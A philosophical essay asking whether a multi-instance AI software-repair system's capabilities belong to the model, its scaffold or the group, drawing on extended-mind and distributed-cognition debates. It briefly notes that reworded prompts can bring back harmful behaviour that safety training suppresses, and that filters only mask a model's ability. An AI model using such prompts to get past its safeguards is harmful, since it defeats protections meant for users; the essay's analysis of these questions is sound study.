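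The researchers asked the model 20 questions with and without retrieval. Without retrieval, and with only a standard instruction to be helpful, it did not recognise Clark's term "wideware" and answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the name's Germanic origins. With retrieval, it got both right. But it also got both right without retrieval when the prompt told it to answer as Clark, so it had probably learned about his work in training. It could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, only when the app retrieved individual paragraphs, one of which mentioned the cat. The researchers judged the answers themselves and took one answer per question, so these results are illustrations more than measurements.

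Smart and colleagues call the overlap between the database and the model's training the redundancy problem, and argue that it is not serious. Someone who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper is using the paper, even if they could have done the multiplication in their head. The test is whether the retrieved passages affect the answer, and the differences between the answers suggest that they do. This seems right about a particular answer, but the overlap matters more for a capability. If the model can already explain who Otto is with a suitable prompt, the database did not give it that capability, though it did enable the model to answer questions about Lolo.

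The paper treats a second difficulty, the agency problem, as more serious. Otto opens his own notebook, but Digital Andy's model does not search its own database. The app receives the question, runs the search, calls the model and displays the answer. It is therefore unclear why the app should be part of the model's extended process when the model could equally well be part of the app's. The paper concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended model, although according to a note this is the lead author's view, and the three authors disagree about how much the problem matters.

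Newer systems largely avoid the agency problem. Smart and colleagues describe active retrieval, in which the model starts a search when its own knowledge seems likely to produce a poor answer. The workers in the repair system also request their own searches, though the scaffold carries them out.

Applying the argument to AI also requires deciding what corresponds to Otto. It can't be the model, because thousands of people may be using the same trained network at once, and it would have to believe the contents of all their files. An instance is a better candidate, but it lasts only as long as its context, while Otto relied on his notebook from one day to the next. If a new instance reads notes left by an old one, the fourth condition fails unless the two are the same agent. A supporter could drop that condition or say that the agent is the whole series of instances that use the file. The second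 option departs from Otto's case, because the file would be what makes the series a single agent, and Otto was already one person before he bought his notebook.

### Four instances, four extended minds

In the repair system, the planner and the three workers share one notes file. The first worker relies on the planner for its tasks and on the other workers' notes for facts about the code, so all of them could count as its notebook. The same could be said for the other two workers and the planner. The result is four extended minds made of nearly the same parts, each centred on a different instance.

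The parity principle doesn't settle which of the four has the capability to repair software, because it treats processes outside the head like processes inside it without specifying whose head to start from. We could ascribe the capability to all four, just as two flatmates can both rely on one calendar. But then we would have as much reason to credit the 72% success rate to a worker that edited a single line as to the planner. If it makes no difference where we start because all four minds contain the same parts, then the parts and their organisation explain the success, as they do in Hutchins's account of the team.

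Wheeler, in *Distributed Cognition in the Analytic and Continental Traditions*, asks whether we should think of individual minds that extend socially or even of group minds. To treat the repair system as an extended individual mind, a supporter would have to find one instance with a better claim than the others to being that mind.

The planner is the obvious choice for the enlarged model. Smart and colleagues observe that in the usual examples, the individual who starts the extended process is also the one affected by its results. The planner sets the tasks and judges the results, so it is more like Otto than any worker is. But the scaffold starts the planner and gives it the notes to read, just as the app did with Digital Andy's model, so the agency problem recurs at the planner's level. Being in charge of a task also doesn't give the planner the ability to do it, just as deciding which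 surgeon operates and when doesn't enable a hospital manager to perform surgery.

The planner and the workers are also copies of one model. If an engineer swapped the planner's prompt and context with a worker's halfway through a run, the centre of the extended mind would move to a different instance, though nothing else about the system would change. Some systems have no planner, such as Cursor's first design, in which all the coding agents had equal status. A theory that puts the planner at the centre would need a different account of these systems.

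Clark and Chalmers see no reason in principle why one person's mind couldn't include parts of another's, given enough trust, reliance and access. They suggest that a waiter might store a regular customer's beliefs about favourite meals. They also mention Nell Wooden, who rarely forgot a name and supplied names at tournaments for her husband, the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered them.

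A worker's note about where to find a function in the code could play the same role for the planner that Nell's names played for her husband. But the planner waits for test results before it accepts a patch, so it lacks the automatic trust that Otto has in his notebook. This check seems useful, since the system repairs far fewer faults without the verifier. On Clark and Chalmers's conditions, then, the planner's beliefs might include some of the workers' notes but would not include untested patches.

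The Woodens' example also shows why social extension doesn't identify a centre. Nell can be part of John's memory and still have a mind of her own, and he might be part of hers on some other subject. This causes no trouble when we ask whether John knows the names of the people in the room, because we have already chosen John as the centre. With the repair system, we are asking who can repair software, so we haven't yet chosen a centre.

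### Coupling and borrowed meaning

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject the thesis even for Otto. In "Defending the Bounds of Cognition", a chapter in Menary's collection *The Extended Mind* (2010), they argue that being coupled to a process is different from being part of it. They call inferring the second from the first the coupling-constitution fallacy, and illustrate it with a joke about a pencil that thinks two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. The mathematician may need the pencil for a long sum, and each mark on the paper may affect the next step, but it doesn't follow that the pencil is doing any of the thinking.

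Supporters can reply that a single neuron doesn't know that two and two make four either. They claim only that a notebook can be part of something that thinks. The case for Otto also requires the notebook entry to do the job of a belief, so coupling alone isn't enough. This reply is reasonable for Otto, but it helps the complementary version less, because that version includes tools that don't do the job of anything in the brain.

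The objection is stronger against an AI collective. An instance is very unlike a neuron, because it can repair some software by itself. Two accountants who phone each other all day are closely coupled, and each may depend on the other's numbers, but we would normally describe them as two people cooperating. Anyone who says that one worker is part of another's mind has to explain what is wrong with that simpler description.

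Adams and Aizawa's other objection concerns the mark of the cognitive, meaning whatever distinguishes cognitive processes from others. They argue that cognition must involve non-derived content, which is meaning that a representation has independently of the people who use it. The words "53rd Street" in Otto's notebook refer to a street only because English speakers use them that way, whereas Inga's memory, on this view, doesn't depend on any such convention.

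Clark has replied by imagining a Martian whose natural memory stores pictures of printed text. The words in the pictures would have borrowed meaning, but we would surely count the memory as part of the Martian's mind. O'Regan argues in a doctoral thesis that requiring non-derived content can't settle whether an outside object is part of a mind or merely helps it. He advises supporters of the extended mind to reject the requirement and look for another criterion.

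When the outside part is another language model, the objection still applies to the text that instances send one another, which has borrowed meaning like the words in Otto's notebook, but it may not apply to the activity inside an instance. Van Duijn and colleagues describe experiments with a small network that researchers trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. The researchers could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position. A later study found that the network's code was simplest to read as "mine" and "yours", not as black and white. Since nobody had assigned these meanings, they are better candidates for non-derived content than the meanings of words in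 a notebook.

An Othello network is far simpler than a language model, and philosophers disagree about whether a model trained on human text has meaning of its own, inherits it from the people who wrote the text, or has none. But the answer must be the same for the planner and the workers, because they run the same model. If their internal states have non-derived content, the workers meet the condition that Otto's notebook failed to meet. Otherwise the planner fails to meet it too, and there is no mind in the system to extend. The objection could still exclude the notes file, but it is no reason to treat the planner and the workers differently.

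However, passing the test makes a worker more like the second accountant, who does their own thinking, rather than part of the planner's mind.

### How far could a mind spread?

Cognitive bloat is also a risk here. If a notebook can be part of a mind, a phone and everything it can reach might be too. Clark and Chalmers use their conditions to limit this. They think the internet would fail several of the conditions for most people, although some files on a person's own computer might pass. They also accept that cases between the two may have no definite answer.

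An AI agent with a search tool is a harder case than a person with a phone, because it may search constantly and accept much of what it finds. Trott asks whether every page a search engine indexes would then be part of the system, and tentatively suggests including only the pages the system accesses in a given operation. That works for explaining how the system produced a particular answer, but not for ascribing capabilities, which a system keeps even when it is idle and accessing no pages.

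Of Clark and Chalmers's conditions, the fourth best prevents a mind from spreading across the web, because it would exclude pages that the agent had not accepted in the past. But it would also exclude any note that a worker reads but did not write. Many of the notes fall into this group, and the notes contribute far more to the repair system's success than the search tool does.

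## Individualism: the capability belongs to the parts, and the rest is equipment

An individualist accepts that the notes file helps the repair system but holds that the file is only equipment, like a carpenter's saw.

### Thinkers who use tools

Embedded cognition, a developed version of this view, holds that thinking happens entirely inside the thinker but depends very heavily on the thinker's surroundings, often in unexpected ways. Blomberg reports Rupert's claim that embedded cognition explains the evidence for extended minds at least as well as the extended-mind thesis does.

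Supporters of embedded cognition can still study whole workplaces. Blomberg's example is a London Underground control room, where the sociologists Christian Heath and Paul Luff noticed that the two staff constantly watched each other out of the corner of an eye and worked in ways that showed each other what was going on. A researcher has to look at the room to explain this, but the abilities being explained belong to the two people.

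In *What Is a Cognitive System?*, Rupert (2019) begins his case with the success of ordinary psychology. For example, people tend to find statements more believable if they have heard them before. Such patterns persist in the same person across different materials, and Rupert thinks the best explanation is that each person contains a stable, integrated cognitive system.

Rupert then considers one of Clark and Chalmers's examples, a Scrabble player who rearranges the tiles on the rack to look for words. An explanation that extends the player's mind to the tiles must still include the player's internal system, the tiles, and the way the player handles them. An embedded explanation includes all three. The extended explanation adds only the claim that they form another, larger cognitive system, and Rupert sees nothing further that this claim helps explain.

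Rupert accepts a limit to this argument. If the player and the tiles were integrated in the same way as the mechanisms inside the player, they would together be a cognitive system too. He proposes a statistical test for this kind of integration.

Hvorecký and Miłkowski argue in *Theoretical virtues of cognitive extension* that individualist and extended theories of cognition differ in how well they generalise. They are replying to philosophers who suspect that the dispute is only about words, since a tool has the same effects whichever theory is right. They point to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who looked for the few features of a problem-solver that stay the same across tasks. Simon even treated a person's memory as part of the environment, because learning keeps changing it. A person stays much the same through thousands of tasks, and so supports general theories better than a mind that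 includes a notebook for one task and a metro map for another.

Hvorecký and Miłkowski also mention the possible reply that systems with very different parts might follow the same abstract principles, and that a theory could then generalise about those principles. For example, Hutchins gives a single description that covers both Western and Micronesian navigation.

With AI, the argument from stability doesn't always favour the model, because neither the model nor its scaffold is always the more stable part. The same trained network may run in a chatbot, a coding tool and the repair system, and keep many of its habits in each. But an instance ends with its context while the notes file remains, whereas people outlast most of their notebooks. A company might also keep one scaffold for years and replace the model every few months, which would give its engineers good reason to treat the scaffold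 as the stable part. Engineers also rewrite scaffolds to suit new models, as Anthropic did when it removed the context resets.

### What a log entry means, and to whom

Rupert has a separate argument against group minds. If a navigation team thinks, some of the representations it uses must be mental representations. The obvious candidates are the entries in the bearing log and the lines on the chart. But "045" in the log means a direction because of the navy's conventions, and it affects the ship's course because sailors read it and form their own thoughts. Rupert argued that public symbols like these don't qualify under several well-known theories of what makes something a mental representation.

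This resembles Adams and Aizawa's objection to Otto's notebook, but it is harder to answer because Otto had a mind before he had the notebook, while a team has no mental representations unless some of its charts, logs and spoken reports already count as mental.

Blomberg replies that Rupert considers only what the symbols mean to the sailors. Psychologists explain people at two levels. They may say that a woman ducked because she saw a ball coming, or describe how her visual system detected the ball's edges. She doesn't read or interpret the representations of edges, but they are part of how she sees. Blomberg suggests treating a team in the same way. A log entry is a number to the recorder and also a step in the team's computation. On this basis, he suggests that a team might be an agent if some of its representations were only steps in its computation.

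This shows that a group's representations wouldn't have to mean anything to its members, but it doesn't show that those representations would be mental. A scaffold's count of failed tests plays only the second role if no instance reads it, but the count is no more a thought than a car's mileage is. Rupert's argument therefore still has force against a group mind. It has less force against a group capability, because a log entry can help a team determine the ship's position whether or not the entry is mental.

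### Only the plotter knows

In *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, Giere accepts more of Hutchins's theory than Rupert does. He says that some of the team's cognitive process takes place on the chart, but that only the plotter and perhaps an assistant know where the ship is until they tell someone. Hutchins, by contrast, has written of institutional as well as individual knowledge of a ship's position.

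Giere's simplest example is long multiplication. Few people can multiply 456 by 789 in their heads. On paper, a person only needs to recall products of single digits, write them in the right places and add up the columns, which gives 359,784. Giere credits the multiplication to the person and the paper together. It doesn't follow that the paper knows the answer, or that the person and the paper form a third thing that knows it.

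Giere separates cognition from knowledge because he thinks the words are used differently. "Cognition" is mostly a specialists' word, and scientists can define it in whatever way proves useful. "Know" and "mind" are everyday words that people use only for creatures with brains. In *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition*, Giere (2003) applies this distinction to the Hubble Space Telescope. The telescope, its computers and its scientists form one distributed cognitive system, but all the agency in it is ordinary human agency.

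Vaesen argues that Giere can't have it both ways. Vaesen, in *Giere’s (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, divides the work of the Hubble system into four steps:

φ₁ → φ₂ → φ₃ → φ₄

Here φ₁ is capturing data, φ₂ sending it to Earth, φ₃ putting it into a form that people can read, and φ₄ turning it into knowledge. In a system with a single overall function, no one part performs that function alone, just as no part of a watch keeps time. But if only people can know things, then a scientist performs φ₄, and so produces the knowledge that the whole system was supposed to produce. Vaesen concludes that there are really two systems, a telescope that produces data and a scientist who produces knowledge. He recommends keeping this individualist picture, which Giere wanted to replace, until someone shows that the distributed one explains more.

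Vaesen's argument depends on what the system is for. If a navigation team exists to produce knowledge, the plotter seems to perform the decisive step. If it exists to put an accurate mark on a chart every few minutes, no member performs the whole function, because the plotter can't draw anything without bearings.

The repair system produces a working program, which is more like the mark on the chart. The planner reads the test results and accepts the repair, so it is the best candidate for knowing that the fault is gone. If language models can't know anything, then after an overnight run nobody knows this until an engineer arrives in the morning, even though the program already works. Giere suggested in his paper on scientific cognition that every existing cognitive system included a human, but he also saw no reason to restrict cognition to places where there are minds.

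### Lifting a piano together

In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig accepts that cognition can be distributed over a group, meaning that several people deliberately work together on a problem and each contributes knowledge or skill. He denies that this amounts to cognition by the group, which Giere takes for granted. For that, the group itself would need a representation of the problem, a desire to solve it and beliefs about how, in addition to those of its members. These states would also need meaning of their own that nobody outside had assigned to them.

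Part of his argument is about grammar. "We lifted a piano" can mean that each of us lifted one separately or that we did it together. Ludwig writes the two meanings roughly like this, where *e* is an event and ∃*e* means "there is an event *e*":

- **Separately:** (each *x* of us)(∃*e*)(*x* is an agent of *e*, and *e* is a lifting of a piano)
- **Together:** (∃*e*)(each *x* of us)(*x* is an agent of *e*, and *e* is a lifting of a piano)

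The only difference is the order of the first two brackets. The second sentence describes one event with several agents, and the group is not an extra agent. Ludwig thinks "we solved the crossword" works the same way. It can be true even if none of us could have solved it alone, and it still refers to no thinker except the people who filled in the answers.

Ludwig's main target is *Recognizing group cognition* (Theiner, Allen and Goldstone, 2010), which holds that groups have some of the cognitive capacities we usually ascribe to individuals. One of its examples is an experiment in which each person in a network tried to choose a different colour from everyone they were linked to. The groups usually succeeded, and they were quicker when people could see only their immediate neighbours' colours, although one would expect extra information to help. Ludwig reports that Theiner and colleagues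 take this as evidence that a group's ability doesn't depend in any simple way on its members' abilities.

They also rely on a social version of the parity principle, which says that a group is performing a cognitive process if we would call the same process cognitive when it happened in one head. Ludwig asks what makes two processes the same. If matching inputs and outputs are enough, the principle is false, because whether a process is thinking also depends on what happens in between. If the details must match too, we have to imagine a crowd of independent choosers inside one person's head, and it is no clearer that this would be thinking than when the crowd was outside.

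The hardest case for Ludwig is probably a team that assembles radios. Each member has learned part of the job and knows whom to ask about the rest, so the team can assemble a radio even though no member can do it alone. Ludwig replies that the members' skills, together with their prompts and questions to one another, explain everything the team does, so a group memory would be redundant. He compares the team to three people who each spend a lifetime on a problem and leave it for the next. They solve it between them, but the group can hardly have been thinking about it, since its members were never alive at the same time.

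That comparison suits the repair system well, since a worker may finish before the instance that uses its notes has started. It also suggests a limit to the argument, because the three lifetimes of work did solve the problem, and a group that reliably passes work on could solve others like it. Ludwig grants that a group has the capacity to solve a problem in the sense that its members' contributions can produce a solution. He considers that sense trivial to the question of whether groups think, but it matters to someone deciding whether to buy the repair system.

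A supporter of group cognition can reply that the explanation in terms of members leaves out the effect of organisation. When the experimenters in the colouring study limited what people could see, the group got faster even though the people's own skills stayed the same. But Ludwig never denied that organisation matters, only that an effect of organisation is automatically a thought. To answer him, a supporter would need to show that the group represents the problem.

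His account is also awkward for individualists about AI. Everyone agrees that people lifting a piano are agents with intentions, but philosophers disagree about whether an instance of a language model has any. If it has none, "the workers repaired the fault" isn't true in Ludwig's sense, and the individualist has no thinkers among the parts to credit. The fault may still be repaired, so an individualist would have to either credit the instances with intentions or accept that a system can repair a fault without any.

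### The Chinese Room

John Searle's Chinese Room is the best-known argument that a system can give all the right answers without understanding them. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to match the symbols by shape and pass other symbols back. The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker. Searle says he still doesn't understand a word, and that a computer running the same program wouldn't either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

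The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the symbols and the paper he works on, and that the whole system understands Chinese even if he doesn't. A supporter of distributed cognition could say much the same about a bearing taker who reads out digits without thinking about the ship's position.

Searle answers by imagining that he memorises the rule book and all the symbols, then works outdoors, doing every step in his head. He would still understand no Chinese. Since the system would then contain nothing that isn't in him, he concludes that it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

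This doesn't quite follow. Searle's liver filters blood although he couldn't say how, and something inside him might likewise understand Chinese without his knowing it. He found this implausible because the part of him that handles Chinese would connect symbols only with other symbols, while the part that handles English connects "hamburger" with hamburgers. Defenders of the systems reply think he is relying on intuition here. A rule book good enough to let him pass for a native speaker would be enormously complicated, and few people have reliable intuitions about what it would be like to contain one.

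Searle's Chinese room argument is about understanding, and he assumes that the room can answer questions in Chinese. In the first version, he can't answer a question without the rule book, so the ability belongs to him and his equipment together. In the second, he memorises everything and can answer questions by himself. By his own account he has gained an ability without gaining any understanding, so he can hardly say that having an ability always requires understanding.

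Some abilities may still require understanding. If someone passed in a note in Chinese saying that the building was on fire, Searle would send out an appropriate reply and stay where he was, because he couldn't understand the note. If using Chinese includes acting on messages as well as answering them, he can't do it. The same question arises for software repair, though less sharply, because we can judge a repair by whether the patch fixes the fault.

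### Does a scaffold bring out an ability or add one?

AI evaluators have their own version of individualism, in which a scaffold elicits a capability that training has already put into the model's parameters. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, testers use the best available scaffolds to estimate the full capability that an attacker could extract from a model. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI includes scaffolding and tools among the techniques for eliciting what a model can do. Both documents treat the scaffold as a way of getting at something in the model, though neither sets out a theory of where capabilities reside.

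They have a practical reason to do so. Writing a scaffold takes far less time and money than training a model, so anyone who steals a model's parameters could soon have a good scaffold too. A tester who ran the repair system's model in a bare loop and reported 18% would badly underestimate what a thief could do with it. The tester should record the 72% when the purpose is to decide how well to guard the parameters.

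Individualists can also point out that all four instances run the same model. A navigation team combines several people's skills, but in the repair system one set of parameters produces every plan and patch. We say that a novelist can write novels even if she works from a drawer full of notes, and we don't mention the drawer. Individualists can likewise ascribe a capability to a model without mentioning the notes file it uses.

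The comparison is fair, but it depends on knowing what conditions are normal for a novelist. Any writer can expect to have paper, time and a drawer, but no such conditions are normal for a model. Engineers had to work out how to divide the repair tasks, what to save and when to run the tests, and other designs would have produced different success rates.

The computational linguist Tal Linzen rejects this way of talking about models. Trott quotes him as saying that a language model combined with a Python interpreter is "no longer an LLM", even if it looks like one to customers. Trott adds a scientific reason for distinguishing the two. Psychologists disagree about how much of people's ability to work out what others believe is learned from language alone. If a bare language model passes tests of this ability, that is some evidence that language is enough. If it passes only with a separate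 working memory attached, the result supports a different theory, and a researcher who called both systems "the model" would miss the difference.

An evaluator could accept Linzen's definition and still attribute the combined system's ability to the model, since renaming a system doesn't show which part the ability comes from. It would be more useful to ask whether the scaffold supplies anything the parameters lack. With Digital Andy, the chatbot that answers as Clark, a suitable prompt brought out what the model had already learned about Otto, but the app had to supply the paragraph about Clark's cat.

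The elicitation view becomes implausible when a tool performs most of the task. Suppose an engineer connects a language model to a chess program and the model passes every position to it. The combination would play superb chess, but nobody would say that the chess program had revealed an ability already in the model's parameters. The model's own contribution is the ability to call the program when needed and report its move. If any scaffold could count as suitable conditions for showing what a model can do, the model would have every ability of every tool it could call, and individualists would face their own version of the bloat problem.

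The repair system falls between these cases. The elicitation view fits the patches and the notes file quite well, since the model writes all the patches and the file contains only text that the instances wrote. It fits the verifier less well, because the test results are information that no scaffold could have drawn out of the model, and the system repairs far fewer faults without them.

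## Ability without cognition: a system can have a capability whether or not it thinks

Scientists often ascribe abilities to things that obviously don't think. Harding and Sharadin repeat some examples: certain enzymes can't digest fibrous proteins, and physicists hoped a detector at the Large Hadron Collider would be able to detect the Higgs boson. If ability doesn't require a mind in these cases, we may be able to say what an AI collective can do without settling the disputes about group thinking or borrowed meaning.

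### Succeeding when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin start from an analysis that they believe AI researchers already use, mostly without stating it. On this analysis, a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some background conditions. A model that fails with one prompt can therefore still have the ability if it reliably succeeds with another, but a lucky success does not count. They imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each piece of text at random. UNIFORM could by chance produce anything a language model produces, but very few claims about what it can do are true.

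A model can also succeed by coincidence. Suppose a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but the model isn't adding. If the prompt for every sum gave away the answer like this, the model would score 100% without doing any arithmetic.

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. If *M* is the model, φ the task, *B* the background conditions and *q* a question that tests the task, their definition is roughly:

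*M* can do φ ⟺ there is some *B* in which, reliably across *q*, if *M* tries to do φ, then *M* succeeds

"Trying" is shorthand here, and doesn't imply that models have intentions. A model tries to do φ when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at φ. A good explanation predicts what would have happened if things had been different, so the test for trying is to change the input. An output is an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes. With the question "What is 23 + 34?", one would expect the following:

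| Extra instruction in the prompt | Output if 23 becomes 24 | Output if "+" becomes "plus" | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 57 | Adding |
| Output 57 whatever the question is | 57 | 57 | Following the instruction |
| Output a random number from 50 to 60 | Any number in the range | Any number in the range | Picking at random |

An attempt doesn't have to succeed. A model that answers 56, and then 57 when 23 becomes 24, may be adding badly.

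The evaluator discards every output that isn't an attempt. Suppose a model refuses 90 out of 100 requests for a phishing email and writes a convincing one in nine of the other ten cases. It succeeds on 9% of the requests but 90% of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin think safety training mostly makes a model try less often and leaves the capability in place, which would explain why cleverly worded prompts can bring the harmful behaviour back.

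If we read the definition as an ordinary "if … then" statement, however, a rock would count as able to write a phishing email, because it never tries and so never fails. To exclude the rock, we have to require some attempts. Harding and Sharadin don't set a minimum, but they advise caution about any model that tries on only a narrow range of questions.

They also acknowledge that a behavioural test can't distinguish two processes that always produce the same outputs, such as understanding a sentence and exploiting statistics about which words occur together. They suggest looking inside the model in such cases, though this may be unnecessary for someone who only wants to know whether the system will do the job.

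### When the scaffold counts as background

The definition requires only that the model succeed under some background conditions, however elaborate. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adopts Harding and Sharadin's terms and counts auxiliary tools and the budget for running the model as background conditions. An evaluator could easily add the notes file, the verifier and the other instances.

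But if the elicitation view sets no limits on the scaffold, the repair system has no capability that its model lacks. The model repairs 72% of faults with the full scaffold, so it would count as able to repair most faults. No experiment could show that the system has a capability the model lacks, because any success with any scaffold would count as the model's own.

It leads to strange results when a system contains two models. Suppose an engineer gives the planner's job to the weaker model and leaves the stronger model in the workers, and the system still repairs most faults. The weaker model is then in background conditions where most faults get repaired. It might also pass the test for trying, since its plans would change with the fault and not with the wording of the report. We would have to say that the weaker model can repair most faults, although it repairs only 6% of them when it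 fills every role.

Harding and Sharadin have a rule that prevents this. If evaluators hold some feature of the scaffold fixed in all their evaluations, it makes sense to treat that feature as part of the model. This fixed-point perspective, as they call it, explains why they would count a complex scaffold as creating a new model. The 72% then belongs to the new model, which contains the old one.

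The rule works well for a product that customers always buy whole, but less well for an experiment like the one on the repair system, where some comparisons hold the model fixed and change the scaffold, and others do the reverse. The rule also makes the boundary depend on what evaluators happen to do. If a rival company tested the same model in its own scaffold, the original scaffold would no longer be fixed across all evaluations, even though the repair system hadn't changed.

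Harding and Sharadin can accept this, because they treat the boundary as a convention that should suit the testers' purposes. A convention can determine what "this system" refers to, but not how many faults that system repairs.

### A filter that removes an ability

Adding a part to a model can also reduce what the whole system can do, as in a case Harding and Sharadin describe. Companies often put a content filter between a model and its users. Real filters are imperfect, but imagine one that blocks every harmful output of a certain kind. The system made up of the model and the filter can't produce such outputs, but the model still can.

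They explain this by distinguishing a generic ability from a deployment-specific one. The model keeps its generic ability because it would succeed in some conditions, such as without the filter. It lacks the deployment-specific ability because the company has deployed it with the filter. Philosophers say the filter masks the ability, as bubble wrap masks the fragility of a vase.

A model can produce harmful text even when a filter stops the system around it from delivering that text to users. A claim about a model can therefore be true when the corresponding claim about the system is false. We don't need a theory of mind to see this, because we can tell that users won't get the harmful text without deciding whether the filter thinks.

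Both claims can matter to the same company, because the claim about the system describes the risk from ordinary users and the claim about the model describes the risk if someone removes the filter. Similarly, if the repair system's scaffold refused every command to delete a database, the workers could produce such a command but the system couldn't carry it out.

### Dispositions that depend on the surroundings

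The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that a thing can gain or lose a disposition without changing. For example, a key that opens a front door loses that power if the owner replaces the lock, although the key itself has not changed. McKitrick calls such dispositions extrinsic, meaning that two perfect duplicates under the same laws of nature could differ in whether they have them.

Other philosophers, including David Lewis, hold that all dispositions are intrinsic, and Park rejects both McKitrick's definition and her six examples. Someone who agrees with Lewis can say that the key still has its disposition to open locks of a certain shape, but that the door no longer has such a lock.

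Two instances with identical parameters and contexts could differ in the same way as the two keys. Suppose one is in the repair scaffold and the other is in a bare loop. On McKitrick's view, we can say that only the instance in the scaffold can get most faults repaired. On Lewis's view, both instances are disposed to repair faults when they have good notes and test results, but only the one in the scaffold is in a position to do so. Both views predict the same success rates, and both ascribe the disposition to the instance alone.

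Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) describes another possibility, in which dispositions come in pairs: two things respond to each other's presence and jointly produce a single response. If a repair is a joint response of this kind, we have no special reason to attribute it to either the model or the scaffold.

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context. They begin with a battery, a wire and a socket, which together have a disposition to light any bulb that someone screws in. No single part would light a bulb alone, and neither would any two of them, so the disposition belongs to all three together.

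Barack and Jaegle turn this into a general test, based on what philosophers call a fink, something that stops a disposition from showing itself just when it should. A wire that goes dead whenever anyone connects it to a battery has a fink. They argue that nothing can be its own fink. If a battery alone never lights a bulb, we shouldn't say that it is disposed to light bulbs and that its lack of a wire prevents it from doing so. Either the battery lacks the disposition, or we have drawn the boundary of the system in the wrong place.

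They apply the test to three variations on Clark and Chalmers's Otto, all of them people with Alzheimer's disease:

- Otto has no notebook and wanders around Manhattan. The regular street grid limits how lost he can get, so he reaches the museum eventually.
- Notto has a notebook and gets there much faster.
- Wotto has lost his phone in the woods, where there is no grid to help him, and he can't find his car.

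Otto would fail in the woods, just as Wotto does. Barack and Jaegle conclude that the system able to navigate is Otto in Manhattan, and that in Notto's case it also includes the notebook.

One objection is that a disposition can depend on something without including it. Plants need carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but carbon dioxide in the air isn't part of a plant. Barack and Jaegle call this problem profound and answer it by excluding anything that is present across different types of task. Otto needs oxygen to navigate, but he also needs it to play tennis and do mathematics, so oxygen isn't part of the system that navigates. This rule doesn't exclude the agent, who is also present in every task, because they take the agent as given and ask only which parts of its surroundings to add. They don't claim that these conditions settle every case.

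Barack and Jaegle's condition gives almost the opposite result to the fixed-point rule. Suppose the repair system's owners also use it to write documentation and plan releases, always with the same kind of notes file. The fixed-point rule would include the notes file because it is always there. Barack and Jaegle's would exclude it for the same reason, just as it excludes oxygen, even though removing the file lowers the system's repair performance by 32 points. This is a reason to doubt the condition, because general-purpose tools are common in AI systems, and a tool still contributes to one task after engineers find a second use for it.

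The battery example is also simpler than the repair system, because removing any part leaves no light at all. Which parts the repair system needs depends on the standard it must meet. If "can repair software" means repairing at least half of all faults, the system needs the notes file but not the verifier, since it repairs 51% without the verifier. At a standard of 60%, it needs both. At 15%, one instance in a bare loop is enough.

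Barack and Jaegle also consider the worry that any change of context might create a new thing with a new ability, so that Otto in the morning and Otto in the evening couldn't be compared. They reply with an analogy to fitting the line *y* = *mx* + *b*. Changing *x* moves along the same line, while changing *m* or *b* produces a different line. Some features of a context are like *x* and others are like *m* and *b*, but Barack and Jaegle don't say which. For the repair system, it seems natural to treat the fault report as *x* and the scaffold as *m* and *b*, though this is again a choice about what to hold fixed.

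Barack and Jaegle think comparing the intelligence of agents in different contexts makes little sense, but Harding and Sharadin think a fair comparison often requires different contexts, since each model should have the prompts and settings that suit it best. Harding and Sharadin's approach seems more useful to a buyer, who has to choose between two systems even if their scaffolds have nothing in common.

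### Two keys and one safe

None of this has yet required a group to have beliefs or aims. Coalition logic makes that explicit. The logician Marc Pauly developed it to describe what groups can achieve in games where everyone acts at once. Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, writes ⟨*C*⟩φ to mean that a group *C* can guarantee φ, whatever everyone outside the group does. The rule for combining groups, called superadditivity, applies to any groups *C* and *D* with no members in common:

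If ⟨*C*⟩φ and ⟨*D*⟩ψ, then ⟨*C* ∪ *D*⟩(φ and ψ)

In words, if one group can guarantee one thing and a separate group can guarantee another, together they can guarantee both.

Suppose that a safe opens if and only if Ann and Bob turn their keys at the same time:

1. Ann can guarantee that her key turns: ⟨Ann⟩*a*.
2. Bob can guarantee that his key turns: ⟨Bob⟩*b*.
3. By superadditivity, together they can guarantee that both keys turn: ⟨Ann, Bob⟩(*a* and *b*).
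4. The safe opens whenever both keys turn, so together they can guarantee that it opens: ⟨Ann, Bob⟩*open*.

Neither Ann nor Bob can guarantee alone that the safe will open, because the other might not use their key. The pair therefore has an ability that neither person has. The proof refers to the actions open to each person and the mechanism of the safe, but not to a third mind or anything the pair believes.

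The same structure causes trouble for people who check systems one part at a time. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) considers maps of a system's capabilities, where an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is enough to obtain the second. Such a map can't represent two capabilities that produce a third only in combination. A map of the safe would have no arrow from either key to the open door, so someone who followed the arrows would conclude that the safe stays shut. The paper allows capabilities to come from models, tools or human work, and defines them by the transformations of information they perform, without mentioning thought.

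Superadditivity relies on an assumption that AI systems can break. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) identifies it as the independence of agents, which means that any action available to one group can always be combined with any action available to a separate group. The paper treats this assumption as too strong and presents a logic without it. Suppose the repair scaffold lets only one worker edit a file at a time. Two workers may each be able to edit the file now, but they can't both do so at once. Whether they can combine their abilities depends on how the scaffold handles the file.

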